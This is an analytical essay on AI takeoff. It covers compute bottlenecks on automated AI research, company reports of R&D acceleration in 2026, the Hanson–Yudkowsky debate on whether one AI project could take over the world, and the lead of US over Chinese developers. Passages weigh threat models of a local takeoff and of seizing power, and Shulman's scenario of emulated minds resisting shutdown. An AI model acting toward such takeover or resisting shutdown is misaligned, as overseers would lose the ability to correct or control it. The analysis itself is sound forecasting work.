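Economists use the CES formula for this question too. Let L be research labor, human or artificial, and let C be computing power for experiments. If both matter equally at the start,

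research output = (½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ).

A negative ρ means that labor and compute are hard to substitute for each other. The next table holds compute fixed and increases labor.

| ρ | Speed-up from 1,000 times the labor | Speed-up from unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 32 | No limit |

If ρ is −0.4, an unlimited number of brilliant AI researchers would speed up progress less than sixfold. That is barely enough for the first milestone of *AI 2027* and far too little for the second. A slightly different ρ would remove most of this limit, so the dispute depends on the exact value of ρ, which nobody can yet measure precisely.

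Davidson argued in 2025 that estimates from ordinary industries, which often put ρ near −0.4, make the bottleneck look too severe. Better researchers can choose more informative experiments, stop bad experiments early and use smaller models. The opposing argument is that results from small models do not always hold for large ones, so some questions need experiments that grow with the best models.

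Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) estimated how easily labor and compute substitute for each other in AI research, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their basic model, the two substitute easily, with an elasticity of about 2.6, which would allow a software explosion. When they assumed that useful experiments have to keep pace with the size of the leading models, the elasticity fell to about zero, which would rule out a software explosion. The estimates cover only four companies and depend on this assumption, so they do not settle whether a software explosion is possible.

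Evidence from 2026 suggests that compute is scarce but labor still matters. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) calls compute a limit on progress that may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models to more secure systems, and the compute allocated to them for reinforcement learning fell by 59 percent in a week. Researchers shifted compute to other models, which offset about 85 percent of the decline, so they evidently had plenty of other experiments waiting.

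In a survey in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* update from November, staff said what they would give up to keep their best coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run code by themselves, for three months. The median answers were 40 percent of the people on their team or, in a separate question, 30 percent of its compute. If ρ is 0 and research has constant returns to scale, both answers are consistent with compute accounting for 59 percent of research output and people for 41 percent, and with the agents raising a team's output by about 23 percent. This is a rough estimate because it relies on an assumed value of ρ and on 101 employees' answers to hypothetical questions, but the answers do suggest that researchers would rather lose a given share of their colleagues than the same share of their compute.

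### What AI companies report

Companies can now compare these models with their own research. In *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues write that some observers see the growing use of AI in research as the beginning of full automation and a rapid acceleration, while others see it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

OpenAI estimates that from March to October 2026, the share of research tasks its agents completed without help rose from 23 to 46 percent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent. OpenAI cautions that part of the rise may come from changes in which tasks researchers hand over, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026).

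Agents completed 79 percent of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35 percent of those that involved launching them and 25 percent of those that involved writing code to serve models. OpenAI expects the hardest tasks to automate to take up more of researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks, which is the weak-links argument applied to a single laboratory.

If AI succeeded at 46 percent of all research tasks, and those tasks took no human time while the rest took as long as before, research would be 1.9 times as fast. By the same arithmetic, AI would have to do 80 percent of the work for a fivefold speed-up, 96 percent for a 25-fold speed-up, and 99.95 percent for a 2,000-fold speed-up. The real gain at OpenAI is probably well below 1.9, because the 46 percent covers only tasks that people chose to delegate, and checking the results takes time. An AI with better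 judgment than any human could speed up research more than this arithmetic implies by choosing better experiments, and *AI 2027* assumes this for its upper milestones.

People still supply most of that judgment. Researchers told OpenAI that humans had come up with all the central ideas they could name behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. Infobae reports that some people who worked on the first stage of training for GPT-6.2 Astra developed ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent. One credited the agent with key insights, and another said his idea began to work well only after the agent suggested a change.

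The amount of AI labor has grown much faster than the measured rate of progress. Each researcher's agents did the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per day in October, 11 times as much as in May. Since August 2025, OpenAI's version of Epoch's capability index has risen only about 17 percent faster than Epoch's own trend. Most of that period came before the surge in agent use, and a model that benefits from October's research may not appear for months, so the index could still start rising faster. But TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* points out that more activity does not by itself show that science is moving faster.

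Google DeepMind's October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although some parts of the work are becoming automated. *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026) reports that AI wrote more than 75 percent of the company's production code, but that about 88 percent of code changes still needed human work. It also reports that the share of changes researchers handed over completely to AI rose from 7.5 percent in April to 11.9 percent in September.

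DeepMind also tracks its models on an index built from 92 tests. The index rose by 0.118 points a month after April 1, compared with 0.091 before. This 30 percent increase was not statistically significant, but six months of noisy data can't rule out a real speed-up of that size. The data do count against the large multiples that the models in this section predict for later stages. Argon scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more computing power and investment.

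Six weeks later, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, attributed more of the progress to AI. Mathur (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*, reports that he thinks self-improvement is driving the recent leap in Gemini's abilities, though he gave no figures. Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad* adds that he traced much of the improvement to investments made six or seven months earlier and denied any sudden change. His remark also covered newer models than the October report did, so both can be right if AI's contribution is growing but still modest.

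The OpenAI survey, OpenAI's index and DeepMind's index are all consistent with a speed-up of roughly 15 to 30 percent, while METR measured a near-doubling of progress at Anthropic. The companies' indexes also reflect more chips and larger budgets, so they may overstate AI's contribution. All of these speed-ups are far below the fivefold speed-up at the first milestone of *AI 2027*. Even so, staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind who spoke to the consultancy Gladstone AI expected full recursive self-improvement to begin within 3 to 12 months, and OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

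### If the gaps are large

Most of these models assume that returns to research are the same at every level of ability. In 2008, Yudkowsky argued instead that progress would be uneven, because improvements are easy to find in some parts of the space of possible designs and hard to find in others.

Software progress can lose the speed it has gained if it reaches a stretch where improvements are harder to find. Suppose r is 2 and software starts out doubling once a year. Ten doublings take 3.3 years and make progress 32 times as fast. If r then falls to 0.5, the next five doublings take almost a year and slow progress back to one doubling a year. A feedback loop can therefore meet the condition for explosive growth at one level of capability and fade at the next. Estimates of r come from past research by humans, so they describe levels that AI has already passed.

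A gap in abilities matters less for the limits on the loop, because it changes when AI reaches them but doesn't remove them. If compute is fixed and ρ is −0.4, research can't speed up more than sixfold, whether abilities arrive gradually or all at once. Either way, chip factories take the same time to build, and software and chips have the same physical limits.

Large gaps would also make today's modest speed-ups poor evidence about later ones. On a smooth path, research should speed up noticeably as agents take over more tasks, and the companies' reports should show this years before full automation. But if AI lacks one ability that most of the remaining work requires, the reports could keep showing modest speed-ups until it gains that ability.

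Meanwhile, companies would keep building data centers. Yudkowsky called this kind of unused potential a resource overhang. If effective compute kept doubling every three months, a two-year delay would give the first system that could do the research alone 256 times as much. A wide gap would therefore delay the loop but let it start with far more effective compute.

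## Who gained from past transitions, and how quickly others joined

An AI system can outgrow everyone else only if others are slow to follow it into the new growth mode, however much computing power it starts with. A few past transitions give some evidence of how quickly others follow. In June 2008, five months before his debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson argued that the first to enter a new mode had gained less with each transition, so a single AI was unlikely to take over the world.

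### Smaller gains with each transition

Hanson calls his method the outside view, a psychology term for forecasting an event from the record of similar events rather than from a detailed story of how it might happen. In *Outside View of Singularity*, the similar events are the arrival of animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about two million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago.

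Hanson had set out his evidence the day before, in *History of Transition Inequality* (2008). When multicellular life appeared, a lineage that was probably tiny at first soon dominated the metabolism of life on Earth. Our ancestors went through several bottlenecks in which at most a few thousand individuals gave rise to everyone alive now, and later waves of migrants out of Africa almost completely displaced earlier ones. Farmers gained less. Hanson wrote that 20 to 50 percent of the later population in Europe, Africa and Bali came from invading farmers, because the locals learned to farm quickly enough to survive.

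The pioneers of industry seem to have gained least. Western Europe had about 18 percent of the world's population in 1500, and Hanson doubted that more than half of the people alive today descend from those Europeans. If so, their share grew by a factor of at most about 2.8, although Hanson gives 2.5. He added that they gained more in output than in descendants.

He offers three reasons for the decline. The first is that the economy now doubles in fewer human generations. Suppose pioneers have 1 percent more surviving children per generation than everyone else, and keep that advantage for one doubling time. If a generation lasts 25 years, the effect is far smaller in each successive mode.

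| Growth mode | Doubling time | Generations per doubling | Pioneers' relative gain in one doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 250,000 years | 10,000 | They displace everyone else |
| Farming | 900 years | 36 | 43% |
| Industry | 15 years | 0.6 | 0.6% |

Hanson admits that this reason depends on how long a generation lasts. For software, a generation could be the time needed to make a copy. If copying takes an hour and the economy doubles every month, one doubling contains about 720 generations, far more than under farming. So with AI, this reason could favor the pioneers.

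Hanson has more confidence in the other two reasons. When groups can't share information, a useful innovation spreads only as the people who have it displace those who don't. Speech, writing and trade let others copy the innovation and survive. Groups that depend on one another also find it harder to displace each other, and interdependent regions have grown larger. Hanson thinks the pioneer of industry was Western Europe as a whole. Britain started the transition but gained little on its neighbors, while Western Europe gained a lot on everyone else. He repeated all three reasons three and a half years later in *The Future of Inequality*.

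A reader of *Outside View of Singularity* objected that farms and factories are easy to copy because people can see how they work, whereas an AI's owner can keep its code on a private server. Even robots could carry the code in tamper-proof hardware. This is a serious objection to the argument from shared information, but a weaker one to the argument from interdependence, because the owner would still need chips, electricity and customers.

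### Farmers who moved and neighbors who learned

Later research on ancient DNA contradicts Hanson's figure for farming in Europe. LaPolice, Williams and Huber (2025), in *Modeling the European Neolithic expansion suggests predominant within-group mating*, fitted simulations to the ancestry of 618 Neolithic Europeans and the speed at which farming spread, about one kilometer a year. More than 75 percent of ancestry across Neolithic Europe came from the incoming farmers. The simulations could reproduce this share only if farmers and foragers rarely had children together and fewer than one farmer in a thousand converted a forager to farming each year.

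Hanson's 20 to 50 percent was a reasonable estimate in 2008, because early studies of DNA inherited through the mother had suggested that local foragers contributed much more. The newer evidence makes the farmers' advantage look much closer to that of the first humans.

Farmers may have gained this much without conquering anyone. Tsoupas, Reyna-Blanco and colleagues (2025), in *Local increases in admixture with hunter-gatherers followed the initial expansion*, studied 67 prehistoric genomes along the route from the Aegean into central Europe. They infer that the farming population was about five times as large as the foraging one and that competition between the two was limited. In some places foragers and farmers lived near each other for thousands of years and interbred more as time went on, but most of the foragers did not copy farming.

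Groups closer to where farming began adopted it much more readily. LaPolice and colleagues note that several genetically distinct groups in the Fertile Crescent took up farming independently, and that foragers in Anatolia became farmers before their descendants moved into Europe. So farming seems to have followed the pattern Hanson describes for industry, in which a whole region, rather than a single group, entered the new mode and gained relative to outsiders.

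### How long Britain stayed ahead

Britain's lead looks larger when measured by output than by descendants. Forethought reports that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and estimates that a similar gain from AI would take the United States to about 70 percent. American output is now about a third of the rest of the world's, and multiplying that ratio by eight gives the United States 73 percent of the total. Britain started with such a small share that its eightfold rise left it far short of half the world's output.

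According to *British Economic Growth and Development*, other countries had begun to emulate Britain's Industrial Revolution by the late nineteenth century, and they grew faster than Britain after 1870. By the early twentieth century, the United States had the highest income per person. The United States and Germany overtook Britain mainly by moving workers out of agriculture, later than Britain had, and by improving services, rather than by pulling ahead in manufacturing.

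British output grew by about 2 percent a year from the 1780s and was about six times as large by 1870. Britain's lead over the first large followers therefore lasted about two and a half doublings of British output. Farming took about 3,000 years to spread 3,000 kilometers across Europe, which is a little over three doublings of the farming economy at one doubling every 900 years. Both figures are close to the three doublings used earlier to illustrate Hanson's idea that a lead might last for a fixed number of doublings.

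If that ratio held for AI, how far the leader got before others caught up would depend heavily on the spacing of growth modes. Its lead would be long enough to move through modes so closely spaced that they were nearly continuous, but too short to get past the first of several wide ones.

The ratio is only a rough guide, because the 3,000 years measure how fast farmers arrived rather than how fast foragers could learn to farm. Many countries also took far longer than Germany or the United States to industrialize after Britain. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) describes how industrializing nations pulled away from the rest, and compares AI with that period. In Forethought's figures for 2022, output per person was about $52,000 in the United States, $19,000 in China and $7,000 in India.

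Britain lost its lead while most of the world had barely begun to industrialize. A few large economies following quickly are enough to stop one leader from outgrowing everyone else.

### How much four cases can establish

The two oldest cases can't really be ranked by the size of the pioneers' gain, since in both a small lineage ended up displacing nearly all its rivals. The trend toward smaller gains therefore depends on the two later cases, and the revised figure for Europe makes one of them less different from the older pair. Even a strictly descending order across all four cases would be only modest evidence for a trend, because it would occur one time in 24 if the size of the gain had nothing to do with the date.

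The evidence for the older cases, mainly fossils and the DNA of survivors, also tends to exaggerate the pioneers' advantage. Hanson notes that most lineages eventually die out through ordinary fluctuations in success. After enough generations, everyone would descend from a few ancestors even if those ancestors had no advantage. A recent transition has had less time to produce this effect, so gains could seem to shrink from one transition to the next even if pioneers had always gained equally. Rivals that developed the same innovation and then died out may also have left no trace.

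As a reader of *History of Transition Inequality* argued, the inequality that matters for AI is inequality in power, and descendants are a poor measure of it. A company could control most of the world's output without having any descendants, and an innovation that spreads by imitation won't show up in anyone's genes.

The two recent cases show that people can enter a new growth mode by imitating others, and that neither the first farmers nor the first industrialists kept their neighbors out. But we can't use them to estimate how quickly leads would shrink with AI. Hanson himself gave a 25–50% chance that the series of growth modes would not continue roughly as before.

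### A company that improves its own tools

Hanson's imaginary company UberTool would deliberately try to escape the usual pattern by improving its tools in secret until it could enter and dominate most industries. In his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson asked readers to imagine being venture capitalists and to say what would persuade them that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. Bursts in which tools improve one another usually run out, and Hanson counted no more than three in human history that had substantially changed the world economy's growth rate.

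Engelbart's team came closest to being a real UberTool, although he never suggested that it might take over the world. Its tools didn't make the group radically better at making tools. Hanson doubted that traveling forward in time to see a modern computer would have helped Engelbart much, because the group lacked many small insights rather than a few key ones.

Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart could not have won, but he thought this was because Engelbart's tools left their users' minds unchanged. If computers could help with only a tenth as much intellectual work as Engelbart estimated, the gain would be 2 percent instead of an expected 20 percent.

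The team also relied on outsiders for nearly all its progress. If a company produces 1 percent of the progress it uses, becoming 50 percent more productive speeds up its overall progress by only half a percent. To double that speed, it would have to become 101 times as productive, whereas a company that produced half of its own progress would have to become only three times as productive.

Both men therefore thought that a small team can't progress faster than the rest of the world if it depends on the rest of the world for its progress. Yudkowsky expected AI to be different because a tool that was itself a mind could take over more and more of the work that outside engineers do, including improving the tool itself. Hanson didn't think a single project could bring so much of the world's innovation in-house.

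### Replicators and human brains

Yudkowsky thought farming was too low a standard for comparison. He preferred two earlier events in which the leader did take over. The first molecule that copied itself made occasional errors, and some of the faulty copies were better at copying themselves. This began a cumulative search for better designs when no other such search existed on Earth. Every living thing descends from that molecule, which had no partners to trade with and no rivals that could imitate it. Human brains later gave our species a similar lead over other primates.

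Yudkowsky also objected that Hanson nearly assumed his conclusion by putting brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI in one category. Hanson answered that his categories came from the study of economic growth, where thousands of researchers had tested them on other cases. He said Yudkowsky had worked out his own categories, and few others had adopted them.

The two men's explanations for the early takeovers differ less than their examples do. Hanson pointed out that a useful gene in early humans could not pass to chimpanzees, so the innovation could spread only if humans did. People could learn from one another, so leads within the human species were smaller. On this account, the size of a lead in AI depends on whether an improvement can pass from one system to another.

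Yudkowsky replied that people can't install a better algorithm for the cortex, so they would be shut out as completely as chimpanzees were. Hanson asked why the improvement would not spread to other AI systems. His question matters because a barrier between machines and people would let machines as a group leave people behind, but a local takeoff, in which one AI gets ahead of all the others, also needs a barrier between AIs. Secrecy could provide one, as could designs so different that an improvement to one was useless in another.

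Hanson returned to the comparison with primates in his book *The Age of Em*, in a passage that Muehlhauser (2016) reproduces in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*. The passage gives fifteen reasons to doubt a "local explosion", Hanson's name for a local takeoff in which a small team and its AI succeed within days to months by keeping a powerful new design secret. He argues that human brains differ only modestly from those of other primates, and that humans won mainly by sharing culture. Sharing may have a threshold, so that a small difference in brains had a huge effect once people could build on what others had learned. If so, humans took over through the work of many minds, which makes their takeover a poor precedent for one mind working alone.

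Some of Hanson's other reasons look weaker now. He wrote that the overall design of an AI system had made only a modest difference in 60 years of research, and that new designs were becoming rarer. A year later, researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. But they published it and other companies adopted it, which supports his view that useful innovations leak. A reader of the excerpt complained that the works Hanson cites give much weaker support than his confident assertions need, and Muehlhauser agreed.

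### Minds that can be copied

Hanson felt he understood brain emulations, or "ems", better than any other kind of AI. In *Brain emulation economies* (Angle Journal, 2015), he describes how engineers would scan a particular human brain and build a computer model that processes signals in the same way. He went through the likely steps in his debate with Yudkowsky.

He expected dozens of groups to try to emulate a brain once a project with a 1 percent chance of success cost less than a billion dollars. Most would fail, but news of the first success would attract enormous investment. Because there are only so many ways to emulate a brain, he did not expect the leader to be much more than a year ahead. The first emulations might cost more to run than human workers earn. Teams would then cut the cost by several orders of magnitude, mostly through small improvements, and begin selling emulations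 once they were cheaper than people. Regulators and customers might need months or years to accept them. The winner could make trillions of dollars, and its country might dominate the world as much as Britain once did.

Carl Shulman thought this left out the most important property of emulations, that their owners can copy them. The first project could scan a few experts who shared its aims. Instead of the thousands of specialists it could hire before, it would have millions, all starting with the same loyalties. It could run them at high speed, test copies for disloyalty and regularly replace them with saved versions. Such a group might keep secrets far better than a human organization. Shulman noted that the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union because some of its scientists sympathized with communism, but kept its secrets from the Nazis much more successfully.

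He also gave a simple model of how the group would improve its own software. If h is the amount of hardware and e is the number of emulated researchers each unit can run, knowledge of how to design emulations grows at a rate of h × e. When e rises in proportion to knowledge, knowledge doubles at regular intervals, and ten times as much hardware makes each interval a tenth as long. A government could therefore speed up the project greatly by giving it most of the nation's data centers. Shulman expected any major government that understood the technology to seize it.

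Hanson replied that a company seeking profit would choose people to scan for their sanity and earning power, not for fanatical loyalty. He pointed out that twins fight and ideological movements split. He also thought Shulman had misunderstood the economics, because using an emulation in-house costs the company whatever a customer would have paid for it, and anyone with money can pay for research. James Miller, another guest in the debate, added that a rival with a worse design but good prospects could raise as much money as it needed.

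Shulman replied persuasively that the company with the cheapest emulations gets more research for its money as long as it doesn't sell them to rivals, and that selling them might give the design away. His argument is strongest if a government or company prefers control to immediate profit, and Hanson's if several projects compete for revenue, as Hanson expected.

Shulman also saw a conflict between two of Hanson's expectations. In Hanson's scenario, competition pushes the wages of emulations down to the cost of running them, and owners stop running those that can't pay. If millions of copies of one person accepted this peacefully, their owners would have the kind of control over them that a single group would need to take over the world. If the copies resisted, the owners might lose their property. Hanson could partly answer this, because courts and police can keep order among workers who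 are not perfectly loyal to anyone. But Shulman doubted that such institutions would hold when nearly the whole population expected to be shut down next.

### Faster modes within a few years

Hanson expected an economy of emulations to settle into a steady new growth rate, as economies had after earlier transitions, but he conceded that it might reach even faster modes, or the ultimate limits to growth, within a few years. That interval would be short mostly because the economy would be doubling so quickly, rather than because growth modes form a near-continuum.

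The past modes in Hanson's paper lasted about eight doublings, which would take eight months if the economy doubled monthly and eight weeks if it doubled weekly. According to the notes for an interview with Hanson on Economic Rockstar, the age of emulations would last about two years. That is 24 doublings at the monthly pace and 104 at the weekly one, so this mode could include many more doublings than any before it and still be over very quickly. His concession places the next modes close together in years but allows wide steps between them.

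It also makes the length of a lead matter more. A leader with the one-year head start Hanson allowed for would double twelve times in that year if it doubled every month. Judging by past modes, it could be ready to leave the new mode before anyone else had entered it.

Hanson could reply that the year begins when the first emulation works, not when growth reaches its new pace. Emulations would at first be too expensive to sell, and the factories that make their chips would still be growing at an industrial pace. Rivals would use that year to catch up. This reply is reasonable if emulations take a year or more to become cheap and widely useful.

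Yudkowsky and Shulman each gave a reason to think that progress would be faster. Yudkowsky argued that anyone who understood an emulation well enough to make it a thousand times cheaper, without driving it insane, could also make it smarter. Shulman questioned whether a million copies running a thousand times as fast as people would fail to design a better kind of AI within a month, since they would do about 83 million years of human work in that time. If either is right, the growth mode after emulations may be close enough for a leader to reach during even a brief lead.

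Hanson thought the easy improvements would come first and the remaining ones would be very hard, though he conceded that such a rich society might manage them. Even then, the whole economy could pass through several growth modes in a few years without a local takeoff, as long as followers never fell more than a month or two behind.

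## How far ahead leading AI developers are, and how fast others catch up

Hanson could only guess how far ahead the first team to emulate a brain would be, but testers can measure the lead of today's top AI developers. Most recent estimates put the best Chinese models, and the best models that anyone can download, four to eight months behind the best American ones. The lag could be quite different in a takeoff, because much of what keeps it short depends on the leaders' choices.

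### Looking backward and looking forward

Testers usually measure the gap between developers by taking the follower's best model and finding out how long ago the leader had one equally good. Catch-up time, L, is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. The two measures are equal only if both sides progress at the same steady pace.

Suppose a follower is 7 points behind the leader on Epoch AI's capability index and gains 14 points a year, so it needs six months to reach the leader's current level. If the leader also gains 14 points a year, it passed the follower's current level six months ago. If the leader has recently sped up to 28 points a year, it passed that level only three months ago. Measuring the lag by how long ago the leader passed the follower's level therefore understates the time the follower needs to catch up when the leader has sped up.

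In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) calculated both lags for Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July. K3's preliminary score on Epoch's index fell between those of two American models released 4.4 and 5.3 months earlier. But on the trend at the time, Chinese models would not match Anthropic's Mythos Preview until March 2027, 11 months after it was announced. On the trend lines of the two fastest-improving Chinese companies, that lag would be a little under nine months.

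### Current estimates

Developers of open-weight models publish the trained model, so anyone can run it. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so the lag of open models and the lag of Chinese models are largely the same.

Epoch AI measured how far the best open model lagged behind the best closed model on each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026. It counted back to the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than that open model. The average lag was four months. This test is generous to open models, because they need to come out ahead in only 5 percent of the resampled data. Requiring the open model to have the higher central score raises the lag to six months. The average gap was 8 points, or about seven months of progress at 14 points a year.

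Governments run their own tests. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) assesses Chinese models on a range of abilities. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared open and closed models at hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a more recent estimate for the same skill.

| Comparison | Period or date | Lag |
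|---|---|---|
| Open and closed models, Epoch AI | January–May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| Chinese and American models, Epoch AI | Since 2023 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier, CAISI | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 and American models, CAISI | July 2026 | About 6 months |
| Open and closed models at hacking, AISI | July 2026 | 4–7 months, down from 6–10 in 2025 |
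| Open and closed models at hacking, Epoch AI | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

The true lag is probably near the upper end of these figures. DeepSeek's own paper put V4 only three to six months behind, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, which developers can't practice on.

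The lag also changes with every release. Associated Press' *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 fell from third in the world on one popular index in July to ninth by mid-September because four American companies had released newer models. Analysts expect the gap to widen in 2027. In November the United States tightened its restrictions on advanced chips, including remote use of chips in Southeast Asian data centers, and The Straits Times' *China AI performance gap with US likely to widen* reports that Tencent expects its model training to slow.

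### Models that companies keep to themselves

All these estimates date a model from its release, but a company can use a model in its own research long before that. Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026, and the company announced the model on April 7. It launched Claude Fable 5, a public model of about the same strength, in June, about 15 weeks after the February date.

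ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months to the American lead for this reason, since Chinese companies tend to release their models quickly. The correction may need to be larger now. Axios reported on November 24 that Anthropic and OpenAI both have internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. If the companies did that, Chinese models would seem to catch up while falling further behind. scaling01 suspects that this explains some of Kimi K3's apparent catch-up.

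A local takeoff requires one project to get ahead of its nearest rival, and the leading American companies are much closer to one another than to Chinese developers. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol a month after Fable 5 came out, and in July Fable 5 ranked first and GPT-5.6 Sol second. Outsiders can't make the same comparison for the companies' internal models.

### What keeps the lag short

American AI companies have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones. Epoch AI's November comparison of single sites gives a similar ratio. Huawei's Horinger data center, one of China's largest, has about 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that a 16-fold advantage should by itself produce a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen-fold is four doublings, so each doubling adds a little over three months,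 and a leader that gave up half its computing power would lose only about three months of its lead.

The measured lag is about half of 13 months. The institute attributes the difference to distillation, in which a developer trains its model on another model's answers. Companies often do this legitimately, such as to make smaller versions of their own models. But ChinaTalk describes large campaigns to collect answers from American models without permission, including one by Alibaba with 151 million exchanges. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, carried in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), found increasingly sophisticated methods. China denies that it extracts capabilities from American models.

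*Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that the role of distillation in Chinese AI progress is overstated. Training on a stronger model's answers gives a new model a good start at reasoning, but according to the essay, it is not the main reason for Chinese progress, and losing access to those answers would not slow Chinese developers much.

Recent events might settle the dispute. Both Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning, and Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its defenses have cut the harvested data by 90 to 99 percent. If distillation shortens the lag by six months, the lag should now grow noticeably. But the chip restrictions tightened at almost the same time, so it will be hard to tell which caused any change. The defenses are also incomplete, because customers still see the code a model writes and the actions it takes, and rivals can train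 on both.

Followers can also wait a few months and buy the same training data and practice environments from the same suppliers for much less. Published results help them even when the method is left out. Forethought thinks OpenAI's announcement of o1, which included one graph of how performance rose with thinking time, made similar systems much easier to build.

Staff who move between countries seem to matter less. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites research that followed 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019. 87 of them still did in 2025. Chinese companies pay about an eighth as much and have less computing power for experiments.

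Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out that even a company that instantly understood a rival's new model would need perhaps three months to train its own, while the rival moved further ahead. If AI progress became ten times faster and training still took three months, the rival would advance as far in that time as it does in 30 months today. But the leader has to train its models too, so such fast progress probably requires faster training, which followers could also adopt.

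The lag is therefore partly under the leader's control. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate what Chinese developers achieve with their own chips, talent and data from what they get from the United States. ChinaTalk estimates that the lag would be 13 to 14 months without the American contribution. So a leader that stopped selling access and publishing results might double its lead, though it would also lose the revenue that pays for its chips.

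### When most of the ideas are public

Kokotajlo's argument that one project could dominate the world even in a gradual takeoff relied on a lead of 0.3 to 3 years persisting throughout. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* lists several reasons this lead might last. A leading company attracts talent and investment, collects more data from its users and can lobby for rules that hold back competitors. Spies and leaks erode the lead, but they have only a few years to do so, compared with decades during the Industrial Revolution.

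A numerical example illustrates his later correction. Suppose a leader gains 100 ideas a year, of which 90 are public and 10 are its own secrets. Its rival gains only the 90 public ones, so a rival three years behind lacks 270 ideas that the leader has kept secret. If everyone's progress becomes ten times faster, the rival gains 900 ideas a year and can make up the 270 in less than four months.

To stay three years ahead, the leader would need 2,700 secret ideas. Its own research produces 100 a year, so finding the 2,430 it lacks would take about 24 years.

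The result depends heavily on the share of progress, s, that is the leader's own. If the rival has no secrets, then after the initial drop the lead grows by s/(1 − s) years each year.

| Share of new ideas from the leader's own research | Lead just after the speed-up | Growth of the lead each year | Lead three years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.6 months | 1.3 months | 7.6 months |
| 30% | 3.6 months | 5.1 months | 19 months |
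| 50% | 3.6 months | 12 months | 40 months |

Kokotajlo still thinks a company with 30 percent of the relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably dominate. By his rule, tenfold faster progress requires a three-year lead, and the company in the table would take more than six years to build one. So his guess holds only if the company's share keeps growing or a shorter lead is enough.

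One reader asked whether dominance depends on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time, and Kokotajlo agreed that it might. In the example, the leader still has 270 secret ideas after the speed-up. By that measure, the faster pace alone makes it neither stronger nor weaker against its rival.

### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

Forethought asks the same question about whole economies. Its claim that the larger one pulls away when growth accelerates, instead of keeping a fixed ratio, comes from the equation

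Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is an economy's starting output, k is a constant and the growth rate is kY. Suppose two blocs begin with 60 and 40 percent of world output and share neither goods nor technology, and k is such that the larger one starts out growing by 3.3 percent a year.

| Year | Larger bloc | Smaller bloc | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 1.5 |
| 15 | 120 | 60 | 2 |
| 25 | 360 | 90 | 4 |
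| 29 | 1,800 | 113 | 16 |

Most of the divergence comes in the last few years, when the larger bloc is doubling in months. If ideas and goods flowed freely between the blocs, so that each bloc's growth rate depended on their combined output, both would grow at the same rate and the ratio would stay at 1.5 however fast growth became.

Forethought considers the spread of technology the strongest objection to the idea that a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world. Other countries can copy what the leader had to discover, and it is hard to stop them from buying a robot and taking it apart. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leader could probably still outgrow the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading. It thinks such an effort would most likely happen if the United States and its allies extended their controls on AI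 chips in order to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power might also try.

Members of such a bloc might worry about the precedent. If 51 of 100 equal partners can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Forethought thinks a shared ideology could prevent this, and that a single country would not have this problem because its government can stop a region from breaking away.

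A temporary lead might also become permanent if the leader uses it to claim energy in space, since only about a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country with 90 percent of world output that claimed 90 percent of the energy in the solar system would keep its advantage even after growth reached the limits of technology and every country had the same technology.

### Catching up in models and catching up in output

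A country enters a new growth mode only when its businesses adopt the new technology, and they have usually been slow to do so. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. It found that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average, though newer technologies spread faster. Differences in adoption accounted for at least a quarter of the differences in income per person between countries.

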